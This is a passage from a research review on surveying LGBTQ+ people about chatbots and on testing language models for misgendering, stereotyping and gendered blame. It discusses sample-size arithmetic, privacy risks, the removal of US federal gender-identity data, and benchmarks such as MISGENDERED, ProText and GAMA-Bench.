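Surveys about harm reveal little about why people use the technology anyway. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about asking chatbots for advice on mental health, relationships, and gender or sexual health. Some LGBTQ+ respondents used chatbots because they could not afford a therapist or had not come out to anyone. A lesbian in a rural, religious area expected a chatbot to be less biased than the people around her. Others preferred to ask their friends, disliked the chatbots' constant agreement,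 or worried about privacy. One respondent feared that the government might be tracking trans people and tried not to "leave a record".

Thirty-six of the 60 LGBTQ+ respondents felt positive about using chatbots. Even so, they were an estimated 8.5 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to have used one in a typical scenario. The 95% interval ran from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely, which is evidence of a real difference but not conclusive. The comparison group had only 13 people, and the survey relied on self-reports, which may differ from actual behaviour.

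### How many people a study needs

A random sample of the public will contain very few non-binary people. The Williams Institute, a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimates in *How Many Adults and Youth Identify as Transgender in the United States?* (2025) that about 2.1 million American adults, or 0.8%, identify as transgender. It estimates that roughly a third of them are non-binary, which is about 0.27% of adults, or three people in a survey of 1,000.

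The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of the group who gave a certain answer, and n is the size of the group. Suppose a larger survey includes ten non-binary people, and five of them say a chatbot has misgendered them. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/10), or about 31 points, so the true figure could be from 19% to 81%. With three people, the formula is unreliable, and the only possible results are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

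Solving the formula for n gives the group size needed for a chosen margin of error. A margin of 5 points requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 people. If 0.27% of adults belong to the group, finding 385 of them at random would take about 143,000 respondents. A margin of 10 points requires 97 people, which would take about 36,000 respondents.

These numbers depend heavily on how researchers define and count the group. The 0.27% excludes non-binary people who do not call themselves trans, such as two of Dev and colleagues' respondents. The newsletter Erin in the Morning reports a much higher 2026 estimate for a broader group from the LGBTQ+ advocacy organisation Human Rights Campaign, and also gives a figure from the polling company Gallup.

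| Group | Share of US adults | Expected in a survey of 1,000 | Random respondents needed to find 385 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender and non-binary (Williams Institute) | 0.27% | 3 | 143,000 |
| All transgender adults (Williams Institute) | 0.8% | 8 | 48,000 |
| Transgender adults (Gallup) | 1.1% | 11 | 35,000 |
| Transgender or "gender-expansive" adults (Human Rights Campaign) | 2.34% | 23 | 16,500 |

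Even the highest estimate puts a margin of 5 points beyond the budget of most language researchers if they sample at random.

The formula also assumes a random sample, which none of the surveys about language technology had. Recruiting more people from the same mailing lists makes the calculated margin smaller, but the sample still leaves out anyone who is not on those lists.

### Making the most of a small group

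For a new survey, the most practical way to include enough people from a small group is usually oversampling, or deliberately recruiting more of the group than its share of the population. Hobbs and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and set quotas of 75% for LGBTQ+ people and at least 20% for trans people. Their 73 respondents included 21 trans people and 15 non-binary people, while a random sample of 73 adults would probably have included none.

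Oversampling can distort both comparisons between groups and averages over the whole sample. The first round of recruitment reached fewer trans people than planned, so the researchers adjusted their filters and accepted only US residents from then on. Trans respondents may therefore be more likely than the others to live in the United States, and some of the difference between the groups could be due to country. An average over the whole sample also gives the oversampled group too much influence. Researchers can avoid this by reporting each group separately or by weighting the groups to match their shares of the population.

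Pooling combines several years of the same survey. A survey of 30,000 people a year would include about 80 trans non-binary adults annually and reach 385 in five years. This works for slow-changing subjects such as health insurance, provided that the question stays the same. It works less well for opinions of chatbots, because the chatbots may change completely in that time.

Qualitative research avoids the margin of error because it can show that a problem exists without estimating how common it is. If software rejects even one person's name, that is enough to establish that the failure happens. Interviews and open questions can also improve a later survey. Pew Research Center (2025), for example, based its survey of LGBTQ adults partly on focus groups it held with trans and non-binary adults in 2022.

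Researchers can also report results for a small group without a significance test. Such a test will miss most real differences in a small group, and readers easily take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference". Hobbs and colleagues told readers much more by giving the size of each difference, an interval and the probability that the difference was below zero. They estimated that trans respondents were 5 points less likely than others to have used a chatbot in a typical scenario, with an interval from 12.4 points less to 2.5 points more and a 90.5% probability that the true difference was negative.

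### What merging and dropping groups hide

Merging small groups into "other" gives a larger sample, but the combined result may not describe any of the groups in it. In the chatbot survey, 60% of LGBTQ+ respondents felt positive about chatbots, but only 7 of the 21 trans respondents (33%) did, compared with 29 of the 40 others (73%). The 39-point gap has a margin of error of about 24 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, even in groups this small. Anyone who saw only the merged figure would wrongly conclude that most trans respondents felt positive about chatbots.

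Averages over test results can mislead in the same way. On the Dutch test, a score of 50 means that a model prefers the stereotype about an LGBTQ+ group in half of the sentence pairs. The average over 13 models was close to neutral, at 50.5, because high and low scores largely cancelled out. The scores were 79 for non-binary people, 74 for trans people and 37 for gay people.

A survey's answer options can combine distinct groups before anyone responds. *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (Bouton and Redfield, 2026) describes a US survey about young people and tobacco that used to offer seven answers about sexual orientation, including "asexual" and "I do not know what this question means". It now offers only "straight or heterosexual" and "not heterosexual". Researchers can no longer use it to compare gay and bisexual students, and a student who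 does not understand the question has no accurate answer to choose.

One respondent to Dev and colleagues' survey objected to treating "non-binary" as a third gender, since the term covers more than one identity. Some merging is therefore hard to avoid in any table. It is easiest to defend when the people grouped together share whatever the study is about, such as having no accurate option on a form that offers only "male" and "female". Researchers can collect detailed answers, merge them only for the analysis and keep the original answers.

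Dropping a group from the analysis avoids a misleading average but provides no information about the group. If the researchers also delete the group's data, nobody can pool it with other data later. The 2023 survey of people on Medicare, the US health programme for older and disabled people, included too few trans people for KFF to make a reliable estimate. Pooling more years of data could have solved this, but the survey no longer asks about gender identity.

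### Privacy, outing and distress

Belonging to a group of only three people in a dataset is also a privacy risk. If a paper gives the age, ethnicity and university of its only non-binary annotator, colleagues may well recognise that person.

Beuk and Spanakis dealt with this by asking respondents only how they identified within the LGBTQ+ community, so they could not check whether their 43 respondents resembled Dutch queer people in general. Hobbs and colleagues collected much more detail but published it as separate totals, removed identifying information from the written answers and withheld the full data, so other researchers can't reanalyse the survey. Their paper also attaches participant numbers to its quotations, which lets readers combine several facts about one person. Leaving out the numbers would make this harder, but it would also make it harder to tell whether the quotations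 come from many people or a few.

Taking part can also reveal someone's identity to people they live or work with, for example through an email with "LGBTQ+ study" in its subject line. People who have not come out face the greatest risk and may never volunteer. Some of the respondents who most valued chatbots used them because they were not out, so a survey may miss many of the people for whom the technology matters most. Questions about relationships can also reveal information about a partner, because a man who says his partner is a man discloses something about both of them.

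Speech data are harder to anonymise because people can recognise a voice. Weber and colleagues note that few speech datasets identify queer speakers, which makes it hard to test whether software works for them. But publishing such labels would put the speakers' privacy at risk. One German dataset uses podcasts and videos by people who publicly identify as queer. That lowers the risk of outing anyone, although people who speak openly on a podcast have not necessarily agreed to appear in a research dataset.

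Questions about harm can be upsetting. Felkner and colleagues warned participants about the content, let them stop at any time and explained that only short excerpts from their answers would become public. Dev and colleagues made every question optional so that respondents could limit their emotional effort. They did not pay respondents, while Hobbs and colleagues paid $10 for a survey that took 35 minutes on average. Researchers who benefit from a small community's accounts of painful experiences should budget to pay participants.

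### US federal data since January 2025

The US government used to be one of the few organisations able to survey enough people to study small groups. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which treats sex as a biological binary and rejects the idea of gender identity. According to *LGBTQ Data at the Census Bureau* (Medina, 2026), the order requires agencies to record sex only as male or female and to stop collecting data on gender identity. Medina advises the Movement Advancement Project, an advocacy group that opposes the changes.

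Bouton and Redfield, who work at the Williams Institute, counted about 360 federal data collections that removed at least one question or answer about sexual orientation or gender identity in the following year. Of these, 338 removed questions or answers about gender identity. Sixty-two removed ones about sexual orientation, which the order did not require. Agencies made 300 of the changes through a procedure meant for non-substantive revisions, and only 34 through the formal process that invites public comment.

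KFF examined three major surveys in detail:

| Survey | What the agency removed | What it kept or restored |
|---|---|---|
| National Health Interview Survey | Gender identity | Sexual orientation |
| Medicare Current Beneficiary Survey | Gender identity; sex recorded at birth, now just "sex"; "something else" as a sexual orientation | The rest of the question on sexual orientation |
| National Crime Victimization Survey | Gender identity; sex recorded at birth | Sexual orientation; whether victims thought that prejudice about gender identity had motivated the crime, which the agency paused and then restored |

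Someone who believes there are only two sexes may still want to know how often people who call themselves non-binary become victims of crime. The crime survey can no longer provide that figure because it does not record which respondents call themselves non-binary.

Sexual minorities have lost less coverage in official data. Every collection that asked about same-sex partners kept the question, so researchers can still check a model's representation of couples against official figures. They have no such benchmark for non-binary people. Medina reports that the Census Bureau stopped testing a question on gender identity for the American Community Survey, its large annual population survey.

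The order has also affected studies outside government. Bouton and Redfield identified three privately run, federally funded studies that removed questions about gender identity or results they had already published on it. One was the General Social Survey, which many social scientists use. Researchers with other funding can still ask about gender identity, but KFF doubts that private surveys can replace the federal ones, because few are large enough to support conclusions about trans people. Even the 0.27% estimate may be hard to update, since the Williams Institute based its report on federal health surveys.

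Some losses may be reversible. Medina reports that lawsuits have restored hundreds of public health datasets and web pages. Plaintiffs in another case are trying to make the Census Bureau publish its research on questions about gender identity and sexual orientation. The bureau had tested wording and answer options before it stopped, so the results would be useful to anyone writing their own survey.

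## Testing language models beyond he and she

A survey of 1,000 adults may reach only three non-binary people, but a test of a language model needs no respondents. Researchers write the test sentences themselves, and writing a thousand with "xe" takes about as much work as writing a thousand with "he". A group's small size is therefore a much weaker excuse for leaving it out of a model test than out of a survey.

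### How a pronoun test works

A pronoun test gives a model someone's pronouns and then checks whether the model uses them. Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023), in *MISGENDERED*, built an influential one that works like this:

1. The researchers state a person's pronouns, as in "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself".
2. They add a sentence with a gap where a pronoun belongs. In one example, Aamari has published a book, and the gap comes before "book signing event".
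3. They fill the gap with each candidate in the right grammatical form, such as "his", "her", "their" and "xyr".
4. They calculate how probable the model finds each version, and treat the most probable one as its answer.
5. They mark the answer correct if it matches the stated pronouns.

The candidates come from eleven sets of pronouns: "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns. Random guessing would therefore be right about 9% of the time. Hossain and colleagues combined the eleven sets with 50 sentence templates, 500 first names and 14 ways of stating the pronouns to produce about 3.8 million test items.

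In 2023, language models chose the correct pronoun an average of 75.4% of the time for "he" and 76.3% for "she", but only 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. Testing only "he" and "she" would have shown a gap of less than one percentage point.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that the models failed because neopronouns are rare in training data, an explanation Dev and colleagues had also given, and because the models had learned to connect names with pronouns. The models used "he" correctly for 92.1% of items with a masculine name, but for only 34.7% with a feminine one. That failure also affects some people who fit the two-category model, such as a trans man who has kept a feminine first name.

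### Which findings newer models have overtaken

The 2023 figures are for very old models, such as GPT-2 and the first LLaMA. In August 2025, *Do They Understand Them?* repeated the test on five newer models. Each model answered once with only the stated pronouns ("zero-shot") and once after seeing some solved examples ("few-shot"). The neopronoun columns below give the average of the eight published scores.

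| Model | he | she | they | Neopronouns, zero-shot | Neopronouns, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 61.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 30.7% | 89.1% |

The claim that language models cannot use neopronouns is out of date, at least for short passages that state the pronouns. GPT-4o scored above 95% on every set, and Claude 4 Sonnet did better with neopronouns than with "he". These scores date from July 2025, and companies have released much stronger models since, so even the weaker results in the table are poor evidence of how current systems perform.

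DeepSeek-V3's zero-shot scores are too low for gender bias to be the main cause. The model failed to use "he" four times out of five, even though it writes fluent English and must know the word. The paper suggests that the model saw too little English in training, but its score for "he" rose to 77.9% once it was given examples, so it may have misunderstood the task. Researchers who test "he" and "she" alongside other pronouns can spot this kind of general failure, which they might otherwise mistake for bias against people who use "xe".

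Solved examples did not always help. They lowered accuracy on "he" in four of the five models and reduced Qwen-Turbo's accuracy on the neopronoun "co" from 73.1% to 54.8%. Accuracy also varied with the pronoun's grammatical form. Across all pronouns, Qwen-Turbo was right 91.2% of the time for subject forms such as "she" and "xe", but only 34.2% of the time for forms such as "hers" and "xyrs". Testing only subject forms would have greatly overstated the model's accuracy.

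Names also still have some influence. When the same researchers asked models to infer a character's gender, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" for 98.5% of sentences that combined "he" with a masculine name, but for only 41.7% of those that combined "he" with a feminine name.

### What a comparison of he and she hides

Researchers can summarise these scores in several ways. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on one set of pronouns, and *G* the number of sets:

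he–she gap = |a(he) − a(she)|

widest gap = highest a − lowest a

worst-group score = lowest a

pairwise average = the sum of |a(g) − a(h)| over every pair of sets, divided by G(G − 1)/2

Eleven sets make 55 pairs. The next table applies the four summaries to the zero-shot scores. All the gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | He–she gap | Widest gap | Worst-group score | Pairwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
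| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 3.7 | 95.2% (she) | 1.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3.9 | 9.8 | 90.2% (he) | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.9 | 29.3 | 64.9% (e) | 11.4 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.0 | 39.7 | 49.1% (thon) | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.3 | 68.8 | 1.2% (vi) | 24.2 |

GPT-4o does far better than Qwen-Turbo on every summary measure except the gap between "he" and "she", where Qwen-Turbo shows no bias and GPT-4o shows a slight one. A researcher who tested only those two pronouns would have recommended Qwen-Turbo, which gets the neopronoun "thon" wrong half the time.

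An average weighted by population would hide the problem almost as much. Suppose that 0.3% of people use "thon" and everyone else uses "he" or "she". Qwen-Turbo's weighted accuracy would be 88.7%, barely below its 88.8% for "he" and "she". If it got "thon" wrong every time, the average would still be 88.5%. A weighted average can help a company predict its total number of errors, but it cannot show whether the product works for a small group.

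The widest gap can shrink without anyone being better off. If Qwen-Turbo's accuracy on "he" and "she" fell to 73.5%, its widest gap, which is for "ae", would drop from 39.7 to 24.4 points. The worst-group score avoids this problem because it improves only when the model gets better at its weakest pronoun, but it doesn't show whether the model is bad at one pronoun or all of them. Both measures depend on extreme scores, so they are sensitive to chance, especially when a test has many groups and few items for each.

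The pairwise average uses all the scores, so it is steadier, but it depends on which pronouns the researchers include. With only "he", "she" and "they", Qwen-Turbo's pairwise average would be 16.3 points, about the same as with all eleven, while Qwen2.5-72B's would fall from 11.4 to 5.2. The worst-group score is probably the best single figure to highlight, with the widest gap beside it. The full list of scores is still needed, and it takes up one row of a table.

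### Tests in which the model writes its own text

Gap tests differ from how people normally use chatbots. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) checked whether these tests predict what models do when they write freely. They adapted three existing tests so that each could be run either by comparing probabilities or by letting the model continue the text. In 20.2% of cases across six models, the two methods gave conflicting results on whether the model had misgendered someone. For "xe" the figure was 24.2%. On the sentences from *MISGENDERED*, the correlation between the two methods was close to zero.

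Some of the disagreement comes from crude scoring. The automatic method checked only the first pronoun in each continuation, but that pronoun might refer to someone else, or a mistake might come later. Two of the researchers therefore read and labelled 2,400 continuations by hand. They found forms of misgendering that a pronoun count would miss. For example, given the statement that Elizabeth's pronouns are "he/him/his", some models produced text saying that Elizabeth was a girl.

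Subramonian and colleagues also found that models often avoided pronouns and repeated the person's name or job instead. Llama-70B did this particularly with "xe", although it used other pronouns correctly. The study counted avoidance as not misgendering. That is reasonable for a single sentence, but a model that avoids pronouns only for people who use "xe" still treats them differently. Researchers can address this by separately reporting how often the model used the right pronoun, a wrong one, or none.

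Adding a second person makes the task harder. In *GRUFF*, a German test, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) put up to five sentences about somebody else between the first mention of a person and the gap. In one example, a vet whose pronoun is "sie" (she) needs coffee, a pet owner whose pronoun is "xier" has just eaten, and the gap refers to the vet again. Human annotators filled in all 600 sentences in a sample correctly. Models could reuse a neopronoun given in the text when there were no extra sentences. Adding the sentences lowered their accuracy for every set of pronouns, and in most mistakes they repeated the other person's pronoun.

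The seven models in that study were fairly small or no longer new. But Mewes and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gautam, which found that reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) scored barely above chance on the English version with extra people. The near-perfect scores from 2025 therefore apply to texts about one person, while real emails and news stories usually mention several.

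German also allows a test that English does not, because nouns can indicate gender. "Die Tierärztin" is a female vet, and newer forms such as "dier Tierarzt\*in" are gender-inclusive. When no pronoun had appeared yet, the models almost always chose the right one for masculine and feminine nouns. For gender-inclusive nouns, they almost never chose a neopronoun, even though the only other options were "er" (he) and "sie" (she).

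### Rewriting texts that leave gender open

People often ask chatbots to summarise or rewrite a text, and the model can add gender when it does. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with 640 short English texts by 100 paid writers. Each text identifies someone by a name, a job, a title such as "Mrs" or a family term such as "husband", and refers to that person as "he", "she" or "they", or uses no pronoun. In April 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite every text once as journalism and once as humour.

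Some researchers distinguish misgendering, which changes a gender given in the text, from "gendering", which adds a gender where the text gives none. Rewrites may keep the original pronouns, drop them or use "they". If the original text uses "they" or has no pronoun, a rewrite with "he" or "she" counts as an error.

When the original text used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender in fewer than 5% of rewrites. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one. Gemini turned a social worker of unstated gender into "the nice lady". In another text, a colleague refers to Mrs Thompson only as "they". GPT-4o changed this to "she" in its narration but kept "they" inside a quotation. When the job or name had no strong stereotype, the models added "he" more often than "she".

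The errors were least common with job titles. Kotek and colleagues take this as a sign that companies have trained their models against the best-known bias tests, most of which are about occupations. If they are right, a good score on an old benchmark may show only that developers fixed what the benchmark measured.

Models can also use "they" wrongly. Gemini changed the pronouns of a male florist and a male hairdresser from "he" to "they". The researchers saw this only when the job was neutral or stereotypically female. They did not count it as misgendering but accept that some people would. Tests for inclusive language should therefore check whether the model keeps "he" for a male florist as reliably as it keeps "they" for a non-binary one. The models also made mistakes about husbands and wives, which matter more for tests on couples.

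*ProText* does not include neopronouns because none of its writers used them. Eight LGBTQ+ people consulted for the study, all of whom often use neopronouns, confirmed that replacing "they" with another pronoun would produce usable texts. This replacement would take little work, so leaving it out is the study's main gap.

### Combining several tests into one score

A model can do well on one test and badly on another, so *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) combines seven measures into a single score out of 100. The paper applies the index to 22 models, using the same eleven sets of pronouns as *MISGENDERED*.

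| Part | What the researchers look at | How they score it |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun recognition | Whether a continuation keeps the pronouns in the prompt | 1 / (1 + CV) |
| Sentiment neutrality | Whether a different pronoun changes the tone of the output | 1 − average deviation |
| Non-toxicity | Whether a different pronoun makes the output more or less toxic | 1 − average deviation |
| Counterfactual fairness | Whether a different pronoun changes the meaning of the output | Share of pairs with similar meanings |
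| Stereotypical association | Which pronouns follow prompts such as "My friend likes running" | Closeness to equal use of every set |
| Occupational fairness | Which pronouns follow prompts such as "My friend is a doctor" | Closeness to equal use of every set |
| Performance equality | Whether maths accuracy depends on the pronouns in the problem | 1 / (1 + CV) |

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the accuracies divided by their mean. It is zero when a model is equally accurate with every pronoun. The index is the unweighted average of the seven parts, multiplied by 100. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were among the top models, and GPT-2 and Vicuna were near the bottom.

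A formula based on CV gives a model a high score for being consistent, even if it is consistently bad. A model that used every pronoun correctly 40% of the time would get a perfect 1 for pronoun recognition. Qwen-Turbo's scores from the gap test would give it about 0.84, although it did better than 40% on every pronoun. GPT-2 solved about 2% of the maths problems, so its results are almost useless for judging fairness. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that weak models fail equally for everyone in this part of the test.

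The two parts on stereotypes have an unrealistic target. The researchers exclude "they" because models use it so often, which leaves ten sets of pronouns. Their fairness score is:

1 − average over prompts of Σ (share of each set − 1/10)²

A model would have to use neopronouns for eight out of ten friends to score 1. One that always wrote "she" would score 0.10, and one that split its answers evenly between "he" and "she" would score 0.60 without using a neopronoun. No population share or rule of good writing supports this target. If a prompt does not mention a friend's gender, the best reply avoids guessing, and using "they" is a good way to do that.

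The detailed results are more useful than the index. No model produced a neopronoun unless the prompt contained one. After prompts about jobs, Claude 4 used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%, which Shan and colleagues see as overcorrection of an older bias towards men. Claude 4 also had the highest average accuracy in pronoun recognition, 75%, but did poorly on stereotypical association, a contrast that a single average hides.

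Claude 4 Sonnet's 75% here is also well below the 96.9% it averaged across all pronouns in the gap test, but the two tests use different tasks and scoring. Shan and colleagues count every pronoun in the continuation, including any that refer to other people, and mark a continuation down if it has no pronouns. Almost half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's continuations had none, which lowered its score. Subramonian and colleagues would have treated those continuations as correct.

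### What models write about named identities

Pronoun tests reveal little about how a model treats sexual minorities, because a gay man and a straight man may both use "he". Researchers usually have to mention gay men in the prompt to find out how a model treats them.

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, used a model from social psychology that reduces stereotypes to two ratings, warmth and competence. They asked 97 people how society views seven groups, and put similar questions to GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 2. The human respondents rated non-binary people most negatively, and the words they offered most often for this group included "confused", "weird" and "brave". For heterosexual people, they offered "normal" and "natural". GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 ranked the groups in a similar order but rated all of them more positively than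 the respondents did.

A model can accurately describe society's prejudices when asked without being prejudiced itself, so the stories that the researchers also requested are better evidence. In these stories, a non-binary character met "whispers and sideways glances", and villagers condemned a bisexual character as a threat to their morals. Stories about men featured courage and adventure. All three models are now old, and Ostrow and Lopez only predict that newer ones will behave the same way.

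*Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) offers some support for this. Its updated study includes Qwen3.5, a 2026 model. The study had four models role-play everyday scenes, such as a talk with a landlord or a chat about holiday plans, and varied only one character's identity. In one scene, Gemma 3's character planned a small family gathering when he was a cis man, but recalled an aunt asking whether his boyfriend was "just a friend" when he was a gay man. The study examined whether queer characters keep returning to such subjects while everyone else talks about the holidays.

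They sorted the responses into topics and compared how often each topic came up for different groups:

δ = JSD[P(topic | group 1, scene), P(topic | group 2, scene)]

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far two distributions are from their midpoint. It is zero if both groups talk about the same topics equally often. It was above zero for queer characters in every model and scene, by more than chance would explain. Conversations with queer patients were more often about sexual health or transition, while other patients discussed a wider range of complaints. Letters of recommendation shared many topics across the groups, so models can evidently write about queer people without dwelling on their identity.

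Ghosal and colleagues also removed the identity words from a sample of texts and asked LGBTQ+ annotators whether each speaker was queer. They estimate that 38% of Gemma's queer characters and 74% of Llama 3.3's were still clearly identifiable as queer.

These texts can be true to life, since some queer people do have difficult relatives, but they are harmful because the model gives queer characters little else to talk about. The study also groups trans, non-binary, gay and lesbian characters together, so its main figures cannot show whether a lesbian tenant and a trans tenant get the same treatment.

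Bias can also persist in a model that denies having any. Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, asked seven models to assign positive and negative words to either "cisgender" or "transgender". They scored the results with this formula:

bias = (negative share of the words assigned to "transgender") + (positive share of the words assigned to "cisgender") − 1

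If 60% of the words a model assigned to "transgender" were negative and 70% of those it assigned to "cisgender" were positive, the score would be 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3. A score of zero means no bias. The models showed no bias when the researchers asked them about it directly, but most scores on the word task were above zero in both English and Spanish.

To test whether word associations affect decisions, Hirsch and colleagues also had each model give a medical appointment to one of two invented patients, one cisgender and one transgender. The OpenAI and Gemini models favoured the transgender patient for HIV tests and mental health appointments. Most models favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology, breast care and prostate examinations. When both patients had equally urgent symptoms, the differences shrank but did not disappear.

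The mental health result is hard to justify, because the models had no evidence that the trans patient needed more help. A preference in gynaecology is unfair only if both patients have the relevant organs, as a trans man and a cisgender woman may. Llama 3 got this wrong when it refused a trans patient an ultrasound on the assumption that gender-affirming care had removed the need for one.

### Pitfalls of inclusive tests

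Pronouns do not establish gender, so a test in which a model uses "xe" correctly in 70% of sentences does not show that the model is "70% fair to non-binary people". *MISGENDERED* also gives each person a single set of pronouns, so it cannot test whether a model refers correctly to someone who uses both "she" and "they".

Language models have trouble with singular "they" because the word is usually plural. In a large collection of web text that Hossain and colleagues examined, more documents contained "they" than "he", yet the models of the time used "they" correctly less than half as often as "he". Most of those documents probably used "they" for several people, so the count exaggerates how much a model could have learned about the singular. Models can also misread a singular "they" as plural when they rewrite text. In one *ProText* example, the writer had met "Mr. Jackson next door" and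 said "They seem fine", and Gemini changed Mr. Jackson to "the Jacksons". Software that only searches for "they" would mark this rewrite as correct.

Test sentences are also artificial. The 3.8 million items in *MISGENDERED* come from only 50 templates, so they are far less varied than one would expect from their number, and one badly worded template affects tens of thousands of items. The names can also be odd, and neopronoun accuracy was highest for names such as "Vegas", "Shell" and "Britain", mostly places or companies. *ProText* instead uses texts by real writers, including their slang and spelling mistakes, but it has only 640 texts and less control over what differs between them. A sensible compromise is to use templates to find a possible problem and natural texts to confirm it.

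Publishing a test can spoil it, because later models may learn the answers in training. Shan and colleagues warn that this may have inflated some of their scores. Subramonian and colleagues did not release their data as plain text, partly to avoid putting more examples of misgendering online.

Phrases such as "straight man" are rare, which complicates tests that name identities, just as it does toxicity software. If a model responds differently to "a gay man" and "a man", the reason could be that the man is gay or that the prompt mentioned his orientation at all. Comparing "a gay man" with "a straight man" removes the second explanation but introduces an unusual phrase. The word test by Hirsch and colleagues has the same weakness, since "cisgender" mostly appears in discussions of trans people.

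Ghosal and colleagues compared queer characters with both a "man" group and a "straight man" group. Queer characters differed from both, so the mere mention of an identity does not explain the whole effect. In some scenes the two differences were about the same size, and in others the choice of comparison changed the result. A study that makes only one comparison should report which it used, because "gay men compared with men" and "gay men compared with straight men" are different findings.

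## Studying couples: what same-gender pairs add

A study in which every couple is a man and a woman leaves out same-gender couples, and its results can be ambiguous even for the couples it includes, because one partner's gender always reveals the other's. If a chatbot treats a man with a girlfriend differently from a woman with a boyfriend, the cause could be either partner's gender.

GAMA-Bench, the test of blame by Si and colleagues, has this problem despite its careful construction. Language models first wrote scenarios with placeholders for the person who behaves badly and the person wronged. Other models checked that nothing in the text hinted at anyone's gender, and experts removed unnatural cases. A program inserted the genders only at the end, always giving a man a girlfriend and a woman a boyfriend.

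Another language model scored the replies, including whether they blamed the narrator entirely. The scoring seems reliable enough. When the researchers used a different model as scorer, 97.5% of the gender gaps they compared kept the same direction. On full blame, the scorer agreed with the majority of three human annotators 78% of the time. In conflicts between partners (the "intimate track"), the gap between male and female narrators averaged 23 percentage points, ranging from 7.5 for Kimi-2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro.

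### One gap, several explanations

A little algebra shows why the cause of this gap is uncertain. Suppose that a model's rate of full blame is:

blame = m + a (if the narrator is a man) + p (if the partner is a man) + i (if both are men)

Here m is the rate for a woman who wrongs her girlfriend, a is the change when the narrator is a man instead, and p is the change when the partner is a man. The interaction, i, is any further change for two men beyond the sum of a and p.

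| Narrator | Partner | Rate of full blame | Included in GAMA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Woman | m | No |
| Woman | Man | m + p | Yes |
| Man | Woman | m + a | Yes |
| Man | Man | m + a + p + i | No |

The gap between the two included couples is (m + a) − (m + p), or a − p. A positive a means that the model assigns more blame when the person who behaved badly is a man. A negative p means that it assigns less blame when the person wronged is a man than when that person is a woman. Either would produce the gap that Si and colleagues found.

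Gemini-3-Pro assigned full blame to 88.9% of the men and 66.6% of the women, a gap of 22.3 points. The next table adds two invented sets of results for same-gender couples.

| Invented results | Woman wrongs girlfriend | Man wrongs boyfriend | a | p | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher on male narrators | 66.6% | 88.9% | 22.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Harsher when a woman is wronged | 88.9% | 66.6% | 0 | −22.3 | 0 |

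Both rows fit the published figures perfectly. In the first, a gay man who asks about his own bad behaviour is treated more harshly than a lesbian who asks about hers. In the second, the reverse is true. A developer would also need to fix each model differently, because the first is unfair to men who confess and the second is unfair to men who have been wronged.

The interaction allows a third possibility. If both missing rates were 95%, the model would be harsher on same-gender couples than on different-gender couples by an average of about 17 points. That would be a serious bias against gay men and lesbians, but the published figures would be the same.

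Adding a thousand more scenarios with boyfriends and girlfriends in the same two arrangements would give a more precise estimate of a − p but would not separate a from p. Si and colleagues conclude that models are "consistently harsher toward male actors", and for couples this claim depends on a alone. The results support the narrower claim that these models blame a man who wrongs his girlfriend more than a woman who wrongs her boyfriend. That is worth knowing, since most couples who ask a chatbot for advice are probably a man and a woman.

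### Which explanation fits better

GAMA-Bench's second set of scenarios, the "public track", covers conflicts such as stolen credit at work. Its prompts give the narrator's gender but not the other person's. The average gap in full blame was only about 6 points, but this does not necessarily mean that a is 6 and that the remaining 17 points come from the partner's gender.

The scenarios are too different for that subtraction. A model could be especially harsh on men in relationships, perhaps because it associates them with controlling behaviour, but be less influenced by gender in a dispute over a parking space. Si and colleagues suggest that public conflicts give a model less opportunity to talk about insecurity or emotional repair. A model may also infer the missing gender. In one public scenario, a narrator complains that a coworker stood too close and offers to forget it if the coworker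 takes the whole weekend shift. If the narrator is a woman, a reader may well picture a male coworker.

The scorer also rated how seriously each reply treated the behaviour, from 1 to 5. Ratings for men's behaviour averaged 0.40 points higher than those for women's in the intimate track, but only about 0.04 higher in the public one. The gender of the person wronged could again explain this pattern, but so could models holding men to a stricter standard only in relationships.

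*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence because it covers all four gender combinations. It uses 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post so that the narrator and the other person were two men, two women, or a man and a woman in either role. Four models then judged the narrator. The values for a and p below come from applying the same algebra to the published rates.

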